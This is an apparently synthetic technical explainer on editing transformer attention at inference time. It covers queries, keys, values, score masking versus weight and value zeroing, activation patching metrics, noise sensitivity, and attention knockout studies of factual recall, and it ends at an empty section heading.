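# Probing transformer attention with interventions at inference time

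## What happens in an attention layer, and where can it be edited?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image) and computes a vector for each one. A transformer language model turns the last vector into a probability for every token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Its characteristic part is the attention layer, the only place where information passes from one token's position to another. That makes it a good place to start when investigating which parts of an input a model used for its answer.

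One way to study an attention layer is to change some of the numbers inside it while the model runs, let the rest of the computation continue from the changed numbers, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. This leaves the trained parameters unchanged. How to interpret the comparison depends heavily on which numbers were changed, because the layer computes which tokens to read from separately from what information to take from them, and a token can matter for one of these without mattering for the other.

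### The computation in order

Each token starts as an embedding, a learned vector. That vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a given layer, a column of $d$ numbers. Current models rescale this vector before the layer uses it (layer normalisation). Let $\bar{x}_i$ be the rescaled copy.

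An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. One head computes

$$q_i = W_Q\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad k_j = W_K\,\bar{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\,\bar{x}_j$$

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + m_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r} e^{s_{ir}}}$$

$$z_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O\, z_i$$

Here $i$ is the position that reads and $j$ a position it may read from. $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of trained parameters, different for each head. The query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ are vectors of $d_k$ numbers, and their dot product measures how well they match. The result $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, which many papers call an attention logit. The softmax, the second formula on the middle line, turns the scores of one query into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. A head's attention pattern is the full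 table of its weights on one input. The value vector $v_j$ holds the information that can be read from token $j$. The weighted sum of the value vectors is $z_i$, the head output before the output projection. Multiplying it by $W_O$ gives $o_i$, the head output after the projection, which again has $d$ numbers and can go into the residual stream. The layer sums the $o_i$ of all its heads and adds the result to $x_i$.

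The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and large scores would push the softmax into a region where training signals almost vanish. Their model had $d = 512$ and eight heads per layer, each with $d_k = 64$. The causal mask $m_{ij}$ equals 0 when $j$ is at or before $i$ and minus infinity when $j$ comes later, so later tokens get a weight of exactly 0 and the model cannot use them at position $i$.

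Many models also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before taking their dot product. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (Godavarti, 2026) notes that this standard scheme does not rotate the value vectors. A researcher who copies an already rotated key to a different position also copies the rotation from its old position, but copying a value vector carries over no such rotation.

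A feed-forward network (MLP) follows the attention layer. It processes each position separately and also adds its result to the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Suppose a query has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The third token still gets 9% of the attention weight despite its score of 0, so removing a token by editing its score requires setting that score to minus infinity.

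Elhage and colleagues observe from these formulas that which tokens a head reads from is completely separable from what it moves, and most of the methods here rest on this separation. The queries and keys matter only through the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, and a token's content reaches the residual stream only through $W_O W_V$. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with an induction head, a head that continues repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" occurred earlier and the current word is again "Aunt", the query-key side matches the two occurrences of "Aunt" and directs the head to read from "Sally". The output-value side retrieves "Sally" and writes it at the current position, and either side could fail while the other still worked.

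### Why a displayed weight is not enough

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) report in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of a model's behaviour, partly because a weight leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. In the case above, suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the second token's has length 3. The first token gets about two thirds of the attention but contributes a vector of length 0.07, while the second gets about a quarter and contributes one of length 0.73.

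This occurs in trained transformers, which often have an attention sink, a token that receives much attention although its value vector is small. The sink is frequently the first token in the sequence, often the BOS token that many models place at the beginning of every sequence. A common explanation is that the attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head must assign its weight somewhere even when there is little useful information to retrieve for a given query. In experiments, whether a sink is dispensable depends on where the edit is made (see the comparison of methods on the same tokens).

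Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector, or better of $W_O v_j$, repairs part of the problem, and several of the methods that Ferrando and colleagues survey do this. But a large contribution can still be one that no later layer uses, or one that another head supplies as well. The attention pattern records what a head read. To learn whether the reading mattered for the output, one has to change it and run the model again. In the notation of causal inference, for a prompt $t$, a model $f$ and an internal quantity $c$, the effect is

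$$\text{effect} = \text{diff}\big(f(t),\; f(t \mid \text{do}(c = \tilde{c}))\big)$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the replacement and "diff" is some measure of the change in the output.

### The points of intervention

Every symbol between $\bar{x}_i$ and $o_i$ is a place where $c$ can sit.

| Point of intervention | Symbol | What an edit there tests |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | $q_i$, $k_j$ | Does the output depend on the features by which this head matches positions? |
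| Attention scores | $s_{ij}$ | Does the output change if token $j$ becomes easier or harder to read from position $i$, with the other tokens absorbing the difference? |
| Attention weights | $a_{ij}$ | Does the output change if token $j$ gets a different share and the other shares stay put? |
| Value vectors | $v_j$ | Does the output depend on the content token $j$ supplies, given that every position reads from it as before? |
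| Head output before projection | $z_i$ | Does the output depend on anything this head gathered at position $i$? |
| Head output after projection | $o_i$ | Does the output depend on what this head adds to the residual stream at position $i$, or on one part of it? |

These edits also differ in how much they affect. Replacing $q_i$ can change a whole row of the attention pattern, which sets how much position $i$ attends to each token in that head. Replacing $k_j$ changes how token $j$ scores for every position that can attend to it, and replacing $v_j$ changes what those positions receive from it. Only an edit to the scores or weights can target a single pair of tokens. Editing the residual stream $x_j$ changes the query, key and value at that position together, in every head of the layer, so the effect cannot be attributed to any one of them. A separate section covers the algebraic differences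 between edits before the softmax, after it and at the values.

The two forms of head output are interchangeable for some edits. Because $W_O$ is a fixed linear map, setting $z_i$ to zero or to its average has the same effect as doing so to $o_i$. The projected form, $o_i$, is useful when a researcher wants to edit one direction of the residual stream, or to pass the edited vector to a single later component while all the others receive the original (path patching). Most implementations, however, never compute $o_i$ separately for each head. They stack the $z_i$ of all heads and apply one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show gives the same sum.

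The formulas above give every head its own keys and values, but many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of both. Sharing reduces the memory needed to store the keys and values of earlier tokens during generation. In a layer with 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, each set serves four query heads, so an edit to one $k_j$ or $v_j$ affects all four. The scores, weights and outputs remain separate for each query head. To edit the value vector for only one query head, a researcher must first make four copies of the shared vector and then change one of them. "We zeroed a value vector in one head" can therefore describe a broader edit in a recent model than in GPT-2, the 2019 model family used in much of this literature, where each head has its own keys and values.

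Researchers make these edits with hooks, small functions that attach to a named place in the model. *The Hook System*, from the documentation of the interpretability library TransformerLens, describes a hook point as a module that normally passes its input through unchanged but lets an attached function record, modify or replace it. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists separate hooks for queries, keys, values and the attention pattern, including for models such as GPT-2 that compute queries, keys and values in one fused step.

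### What goes in place of the original

The simplest replacement is zero. An attention weight of 0 means that nothing is read from that position, but zero has no such obvious meaning for a vector. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the average over a dataset because, if a head's output always stays near some constant vector, zero removes that constant too and gives later layers an input unlike any in training. The average keeps the constant and removes what was specific to the input. One can also insert the value from another input, or add random noise, usually to the embeddings of the tokens under study.

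Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing a component's output deletes information the model needs and may also "spoof" later layers by inserting misleading or incoherent information. Only the damage from deletion reflects how important the component was. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that harms the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with the indirect object task, a standard test in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the component's average output, and 17.7% as much as its output on a random other input. By their argument, most of the damage measured by zeroing a component on this task comes from spoofing.

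Replacing a head's output with the best constant can hide the head's importance. If the head writes the same vector on every prompt of a task, the average and the best constant both equal that vector. Substituting either one changes nothing, so the head scores zero importance even if the model would fail without the vector, a failure that zeroing the output would reveal.

Activation patching takes the replacement from a chosen second input, and is more an experimental design than a kind of ablation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. First, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the software stores the internal quantities. The model then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the software overwrites one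 quantity with its stored value from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that quantity carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. Everything the prompts have in common (English, a landmark, a question of location) stays fixed, so the choice of second prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation would instead locate the quantities that carry the prompt's language.

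Copying clean quantities into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted quantities into the clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the originals. The two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components that must both be intact for a third to work. Restoring only one of them has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If one intact component is enough, restoring either one restores the behaviour, and corrupting only one has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This rule calls for caution, because the information may have been in the restored component but had no effect unless a second component was restored too.

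Noise can replace a hand-written corrupted prompt, but the results can differ. Zhang and Nanda compared the two by patching MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible when they swapped the subject for a similar one. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, but call their evidence for this tentative.

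### Reading out the effect

The remaining choice is how to measure the change in the output. Accuracy, the share of prompts the model still gets right, is the easiest measure to interpret but the least sensitive. An edit can make the correct answer much less likely without changing accuracy, as long as that answer still ranks first. The probability of the correct token is more sensitive, but the same change in a logit can shift it by very different amounts depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

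They recommend the logit difference, as do Zhang and Nanda. This is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Apart from a final normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so a head that writes a given vector there shifts the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the other components have written. The logit difference also stays the same when something raises both logits equally. However, it can rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell. In a corrupted run the model assigns "Rome" a high probability, so an edit that merely damages the model will lower the "Rome" logit and look like a partial restoration of "Paris". Checking the two logits separately helps detect this.

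To compare prompts and models, researchers often rescale the logit difference (LD) into a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour, but scores can fall outside this range. Zeroing and averaging don't involve a corrupted run, so studies that use them usually report the unnormalized drop from the unedited model. When no single pair of answers captures the behaviour, researchers can compare the whole next-token distribution before and after the edit, most often with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and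 grows as they differ more.

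## How do edits before the softmax, after it and at the values differ?

The attention weights for a query must sum to 1, so changing one score before the softmax changes every weight for that query. Editing one weight after the softmax leaves the others unchanged, and editing a value vector leaves all the weights unchanged.

For a single head and query, we omit the query index and write $s_j$ for token $j$'s score, $a_j$ for its weight and $v_j$ for its value vector. The head output before the projection is $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$. The formulas below keep the head's inputs fixed, so they give the immediate effect of an edit, before it passes through later layers. They also hold after the projection, with $W_O v_j$ in place of $v_j$, because the projection is linear.

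### Changing one score

Adding a number $b$ to $s_j$ multiplies $e^{s_j}$ by $e^b$. The other exponentials stay as they were, but the total that divides them all is different:

$$a_j' = \frac{a_j e^b}{1 - a_j + a_j e^b}, \qquad a_r' = \frac{a_r}{1 - a_j + a_j e^b} \quad (r \neq j)$$

Adding $b$ to token $j$'s score before the softmax multiplies the odds $a_j/(1-a_j)$ by $e^b$ and leaves the ratios among the other tokens' weights unchanged. How much the same $b$ changes $a_j$ therefore depends on the starting weight. Halving the odds lowers a weight of 0.50 to 0.33, but a weight of 0.99 only to 0.98.

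Putting the new weights into the head output gives

$$z' - z = \frac{a_j (e^b - 1)}{1 - a_j + a_j e^b}\,(v_j - z)$$

So an edit to a single score, whatever its size, can only move the output along the straight line through $z$ and $v_j$. A very large positive $b$ takes the output all the way to $v_j$. A negative $b$ pushes it away from $v_j$, and as $b$ goes to minus infinity (score masking) the change approaches

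$$z' - z = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(z - v_j)$$

Much of the published work on this last formula comes from engineering. During generation, a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, and deleting a token has the same effect as masking it for all later queries. Engineers want to delete the tokens whose removal changes the output least. *CAOTE* (2025) derives the output error from deleting one token and shows that taking value vectors into account can change which token is best to delete. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula and extends it to sets of tokens. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes that a token matters only if it receives a non-negligible weight and its value differs from the current output. This is true for deletion and masking, but not for the edits after the softmax.

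A researcher can also weaken a token without removing it. Since $e^{\log \eta} = \eta$, adding $\log \eta$ to a score is the same as multiplying the weight by $\eta$ and then renormalising. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) applies this edit to heavily attended tokens in an image generator, with $\eta = 1$ for no edit and $\eta = 0$ for removal. *Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) builds it into a forecasting model that learns which time series influence which others. The model adds $\log(\hat{A}_{ij} + \delta)$ to each score, where $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. The small positive number $\delta$ keeps the logarithm finite, so a closed gate suppresses a token strongly but does not quite remove it.

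Two similar edits are not equivalent to adding $\log \eta$ to a token's score before the softmax. Multiplying the token's weight by $\eta$ after the softmax without renormalising leaves the other weights unchanged, so the total falls below 1. Adding $\eta$ itself to the score multiplies the token's odds by $e^\eta$. When $\eta = 0$, this factor is 1 and the token is unaffected, whereas adding $\log \eta$ removes it.

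Code often uses a large negative number in place of minus infinity. Wu and Summa subtracted $10^4$ from the chosen scores, and in one layer the share of attention going to the most attended token fell from 9.47% to below 0.001%. If the mask covers every token that the query can read, this substitute fails, because subtracting $10^4$ from every score leaves the original weights unchanged, at least in exact arithmetic. Adding the same number to all scores multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) uses this fact to drop terms from a derivation. True minus infinity would give 0 divided by 0, an error that would be hard to miss.

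Published notation can also leave the edit unclear. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a mask on the attention scores, but its formula multiplies the softmax's output by a matrix with 0 for permitted pairs and minus infinity for forbidden ones. Taken literally, this would set the weights of the permitted pairs to zero. The intended operation is presumably addition inside the softmax, but confirming that would require checking the code.

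### Masking compared with zeroing

Now suppose the edit targets a group of tokens. Let $a$ be their total weight, $P$ their contribution to the output (the sum of $a_j v_j$ over the group) and $U$ the contribution of all other tokens, so that $z = P + U$. Score masking sets the group's weights to 0 and divides the remaining weights by $1 - a$. *PeekKV* (2026) gives a short proof of this for one token and notes that it requires a weight below 1. Weight zeroing stops after the first step. The two changes in the head output are

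$$\text{masking:}\quad -P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U \qquad\qquad \text{weight zeroing:}\quad -P$$

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, state the first formula for a mask that stops selected heads from attending to irrelevant text placed before a question. *SpargeAttention2* (2026) splits the error of sparse attention into the same two parts, one from what the mask drops and one from renormalisation. Kukreja and colleagues also tested the parts separately, using one edit that removed $P$ without redistributing its weight and another that kept $P$ and amplified $U$. The two parts had different effects on the heads' outputs.

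A second way to write the masking formula makes it easier to interpret. *MomentKV* (2026) points out that the full output is a weighted mixture of two averages, one over the tokens that remain and one over those that go. Call these averages $\bar{u} = U/(1-a)$ and $\bar{p} = P/a$. Then

$$\text{masking:}\quad a\,(\bar{u} - \bar{p}) \qquad\qquad \text{weight zeroing:}\quad a\,(0 - \bar{p})$$

Both edits remove the group's average value, but masking replaces it with the average of everything else the query attends to, while weight zeroing replaces it with zero. Choosing between them therefore resembles choosing between mean and zero ablation of a whole component, except that the average used in masking depends on the query. Masking has no effect if the group's average value equals that of the remaining tokens, and zeroing has no effect if the group's contribution is zero.

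The earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0 shows both cases. For simplicity, the three values are single numbers, first (0, 2, −1) and then (1, 1, 1). All edits below apply to token 1.

| Edit to token 1 | Weights afterwards | Output, values (0, 2, −1) | Output, values (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Score masking | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | 1.19 | 1 |
| Weight zeroing | 0, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.40 | 0.335 |
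| Value zeroing | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.40 | 0.335 |
| Adding log 0.5 to the score | 0.498, 0.367, 0.135 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Halving the weight, no renormalisation | 0.333, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.40 | 0.667 |
| Setting key and value to zero | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0.94 | 0.788 |

With the first set of values, token 1 contributes nothing to the output because its value is 0, so zeroing it changes nothing. Masking it nearly triples the output, because the other two tokens take over its weight. A researcher who used only masking might wrongly conclude that the head reads something important from token 1, when the token affected the output only by holding weight, which kept the other contributions small.

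With the second set, token 1 supplies two thirds of the output, but the other tokens carry the same value. Masking token 1 therefore leaves the output at 1, while zeroing its value cuts the output to 0.335. Something similar can happen when a prompt states a fact several times and a head reads all the mentions. Masking one mention has little effect because the head's attention shifts to the others, while zeroing its value weakens the head's output. Both results are valid, since masking tests whether the information is available elsewhere and value zeroing measures how much of the output came from this particular token.

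The second case extends to any part that all value vectors share. If $v_j = c + d_j$, with $c$ the same for every token, then $c$ passes into the output at full strength because the weights sum to 1. This remains true after masking, but weight zeroing removes a share $a$ of $c$. GPT-2's value vectors contain such a common part because the model adds a trained bias to every one of them, so part of what weight zeroing removes there has nothing to do with the token under study. Weight zeroing can also make a head produce an output that no attention pattern would. With values of (1, 1, 1), any weights that sum to 1 give an output of 1, so later layers would never receive 0.335 from this head in normal use.

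The first case is a small version of an attention sink. Suppose a sink has an attention weight of 0.99 and a value vector of almost zero, so the head's output is small. Zeroing the sink's value vector barely changes the output. Masking the sink before the softmax raises the total weight on the other tokens from 0.01 to 1, which makes the output about 100 times larger and leaves its direction almost unchanged.

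When a token's weight is very close to 1, the formula also becomes numerically unstable, because it divides one tiny number by another. PeekKV sets a lower limit of $10^{-6}$ on the denominator. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the edits on the BOS token of a robot-control model and left out queries that gave BOS a weight above $1 - 10^{-4}$ in any head. This kept 97.2% of queries overall, but only about half in layer 1, where BOS attracts the most attention. The paper's averages therefore exclude the queries for which the redistributed weight is largest.

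Zheng and colleagues also point out that in a layer with several heads, masking leaves the layer's output unchanged if the amount gained from the other tokens equals the amount lost from BOS after the projection has combined all heads. The value vectors in each head need not match, because one head's change can cancel another's. An unchanged layer output therefore does not prove that masking had no effect inside the heads.

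When a researcher zeroes the attention weights of several tokens, the change in the head output is the sum of the changes from zeroing each weight separately. The effects of masking don't add up this way, because the softmax denominator depends on which tokens are masked. In the example with values (0, 2, −1), masking token 1 raises the output by 0.79 and masking token 2 lowers it by 0.52. These changes sum to a rise of roughly 0.3, but masking both tokens leaves only token 3 and lowers the output by 1.40.

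The problem is smaller for tokens that receive little attention. Zhang and colleagues score tokens one at a time and delete those with the lowest scores. They prove that this method comes within a constant factor of the best possible set if the individual weights are small and the vectors $z - v_j$ point in broadly similar directions. In three language models reading 128K tokens, the condition on directions held for 91.2%, 91.1% and 76.5% of the combinations of layer, head and query position they examined. On sets small enough to check exhaustively, the one-at-a-time choice typically changed the output at most 1.16 times as much as the best choice. These results are reassuring for deleting low-attention tokens from a cache, but not for masking the tokens that a head attends to most.

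### From one query to all of them

So far the edits have concerned one query. Weight zeroing can stay that narrow, but value zeroing cannot, since every position that reads token $j$ uses the same $v_j$. With the index of the reading position restored, the output at position $i$ is

$$z_i = a_{ij} v_j + \sum_{r \neq j} a_{ir} v_r$$

Setting $v_j$ to zero removes the first term for every $i$, and so does setting $a_{ij}$ to zero for every $i$. Value zeroing is therefore equivalent to zeroing a whole column of the attention pattern, including the weight that token $j$ gives to itself. In a model with grouped-query attention, it is equivalent to zeroing that column in every query head that shares the value vector. The hook must zero the value after the model adds any bias; otherwise the bias remains in the value vector and the two edits differ.

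In a single-layer edit, zeroing one attention weight and zeroing the value give identical results at the last position in that layer. The results differ in the layers above because zeroing the value also changes the vectors at other positions, which the last position can attend to later.

No single replacement for $v_j$ reproduces masking for all queries. To reproduce masking at position $i$, the replacement would have to equal the attention-weighted average of the other values that position $i$ attends to, which differs from one position to the next.

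### Why a zero vector is not an absent token

Setting a token's key to zero, as in the bottom row of the table, does not remove the token from attention. Its dot product with every query becomes zero, and a score of 0 still adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator. In *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, Gong (2026) derives the effect of adding a zero token to an existing sequence. If the exponentials of the other scores sum to $Z$, every existing weight is multiplied by $Z/(Z+1)$, although the new token contributes no content.

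Zeroing an existing token's key can raise or lower its weight. In the example, the score of token 1 falls from 2 to 0 and its weight from 0.665 to 0.212. Subtracting 5 from all three original scores gives −3, −4 and −5 and leaves the weights unchanged, because equal shifts cancel in the softmax. But zeroing the first key now raises that token's score from −3 to 0 and its weight from 0.665 to 0.976. With values (0, 2, −1), the output drops to 0.03, whereas the same edit raised it to 0.94 before the shift. The effect of the edit therefore depends on the absolute level of the scores, which has no influence on the unedited head.

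The same problem affects any experiment that zeroes a token's whole vector before the layer computes queries, keys and values. The token's key and value are then zero, as in the table, only if the layer adds no biases. Gong notes that position encodings and biases can turn a zero vector into a non-zero one, and distinguishes a zero value in one head from a zero vector for the whole token and from a trained placeholder token. Zeroing a query sets all its scores to 0, so the head still returns the plain average of the values the mask allows.

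Gong proposes a modified attention layer that treats a token as absent when its vector is zero. The layer multiplies the exponential of each token's score by a factor that depends on the length of the token's vector and is zero for a zero vector. In a standard transformer, researchers have to mask a token's scores to remove it.

### Small disturbances and saturation

Instead of removing a token, one can nudge a quantity slightly or add random noise to it. For a small $b$, the formula for a changed score reduces to $a_j b\,(v_j - z)$. The sensitivities of the head output to the three kinds of quantity are

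$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - z), \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = v_j, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial v_j} = a_j$$

For the attention output $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$, the derivative with respect to token $j$'s score is $a_j(v_j - z)$, which contains the same difference $v_j - z$ as the masking formula. These derivatives sum to zero over all tokens, which confirms that adding the same amount to every score has no effect. The derivative with respect to the weight $a_j$ is $v_j$, taken with the other weights held fixed, as in weight zeroing. A small change in the value $v_j$ reaches the output multiplied by $a_j$.

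In the example with values (0, 2, −1), the output's sensitivities to the three scores are −0.27, 0.39 and −0.13. Linear estimates from these sensitivities are fairly accurate even when a score changes by 1. For the first score, the estimated change in output is 0.27 in either direction. Raising that score from 2 to 3 actually lowers the output by 0.21, and lowering it from 2 to 1 raises the output by 0.29.

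Now add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the three scores. To first order, the output varies with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j a_j^2 (v_j - z)^2} \approx 0.49$$

The same noise on the three values gives $\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2} \approx 0.71$, because averaging partly cancels it. Noise added directly to the output arrives in full. Other attention patterns give quite different comparisons:

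| Case | Noise on scores | Noise on values | Noise on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (2, 1, 0), values (0, 2, −1) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Scores (2, 1, 0), values (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Scores (10, 1, 0), values (0, 2, −1) | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1,000 equal scores, values with standard deviation 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |

In the third case the softmax is saturated because one token holds almost all the weight. The output nearly equals that token's value, so $v_1 - z$ is close to zero and the sensitivity to its score is tiny. The sensitivities to the other tokens' scores are also tiny because those tokens have so little weight. Noise on the scores therefore hardly reaches the output, while noise on the dominant token's value passes through almost undiminished. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to avoid this region during training, but trained heads can still end up there, for example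 when they attend heavily to a sink.

A saturated head can still respond strongly to masking. Even if noise on its scores barely changes its output, that output may depend entirely on the one token that receives nearly all the attention. In the third case, the output is about 0.0002. Masking token 1 leaves the scores of tokens 2 and 3 at 1 and 0, but raises the output to 1.19. The local sensitivity predicts almost none of this increase, which is a problem for methods that estimate an edit's effect from gradients.

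The result in the last row has a different cause. When 1,000 tokens share the attention equally, independent noise added to the scores or the values averages out across tokens. Noise added to the output isn't averaged, so at equal strength it changes the output about thirty times as much.

The term "equal strength" needs care when noise is added to different quantities. Adding 1 to a score always multiplies the odds of that token by 2.7, but the effect of adding 1 to a value depends on how large the model's values are. If all the values in the first case were ten times larger, noise on the scores would produce a standard deviation of 4.9 instead of 0.49, and noise on the values would still produce 0.71. The output would also be ten times larger, so relative to it, the scores would be as sensitive as before and the values a tenth as sensitive. To compare the two, a researcher has to scale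 the noise to the normal spread of each quantity and report that scale.

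## What does cutting a connection between tokens show?

Score masking can block attention between a single pair of tokens, so researchers can use it to test whether a model moves information directly from one part of a prompt to another, and in which layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues turned this into a procedure called attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They borrowed the idea from genetics, where biologists disable a gene to learn what it does.

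### The procedure

The researcher first picks the source tokens, whose information may matter, and the destination tokens, which may be reading it. (Some papers use "source" for the reading end.) In the notation above, knockout sets $m_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every destination $i$ and source $j$, in every head of several consecutive layers. The model then runs on the same prompt. If it originally gave its answer with probability $p$ and now gives the same answer with probability $p'$, the effect is

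$$\frac{p' - p}{p}$$

A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore counts as −60%. Repeating the run with the window of layers moved up by one each time gives a curve of the loss against depth.

Masking every head at once covers the case where several heads read the same token and any one of them is enough to pass on its information. Masking a window of layers deals with the same problem across layers. If the mask covers only layer 20, the information can reach the destination at layer 19 or 21 instead, and the residual stream will carry it onwards. Geva and colleagues say they block a range of layers because of this leakage. They tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers and found the same overall pattern, except that in GPT-2, cutting the connection to some of the words at a single layer made no significant difference.

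Cutting the connection across a wider window of layers produces a larger drop, but makes it harder to tell which layer the critical reading happened in. With a window of nine layers centred on layer 30, it could have happened anywhere from layer 26 to layer 34. A reported drop is therefore hard to interpret without the window size.

A drop shows that, with the rest of the prompt in place, the model needed the destination token to read the source token directly in those layers. It doesn't show what information the destination took. Part of the drop can also come from masking itself, which renormalises the other attention weights and so makes the model read the remaining tokens too strongly. A flat curve is weaker evidence, because the information may have travelled through a third token, or a neighbouring token may have absorbed it before the window began.

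### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues applied knockout to the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and to GPT-J, with 28 layers and 6 billion. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple"). In this prompt, "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. They always cut connections into the last position, using windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model's depth.

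Cutting the last position off from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this loss peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reached the last position before information about the subject. This order held whether the subject came at the start of the sentence or later, although the losses from cutting the relation were larger and more spread out when the relation came first.

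A finer test blocked every subject token except one. The prediction usually survived if the last subject token stayed readable. When the last token was blocked, the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. The causal mask makes this plausible, because only the last token of a name can read all the others. By the middle layers it can hold the whole name, so blocking the earlier tokens at that depth has little effect, even though the model needed them before. An experimenter who masked only "Beats" at layer 30 might wrongly conclude that the word was irrelevant.

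Knockout supplied the route and the timing. To find out what travelled along the route, Geva and colleagues needed other methods, and together these supported a three-step account of recall:

1. Early layers enrich the vector at the last subject token with facts about the subject.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. Attention layers use it to extract the requested fact from the subject's vector.

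For the first step, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate vector to rank the vocabulary by what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens at the last subject position also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the early MLP outputs at that position, ten layers at a time, cut this share by about 88% on average. Doing the same to the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

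For the third step, they looked at what each attention layer wrote to the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one layer's output ranked the eventual answer first. That figure fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other words. It was 44.4% when the last position could read only itself and the last subject token, so those two positions carried much, but not all, of the needed information. The answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000, so the attention layers were selecting one fact from many candidates rather than copying the top-ranked word.

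The roles of attention and MLP layers in the first step may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the whole output of attention or MLP layers, a coarser edit also called knockout, and found that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs to recall at the last subject token. This result concerns how the model builds the subject's vector, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the last position reads that vector later.

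### Detours through other tokens

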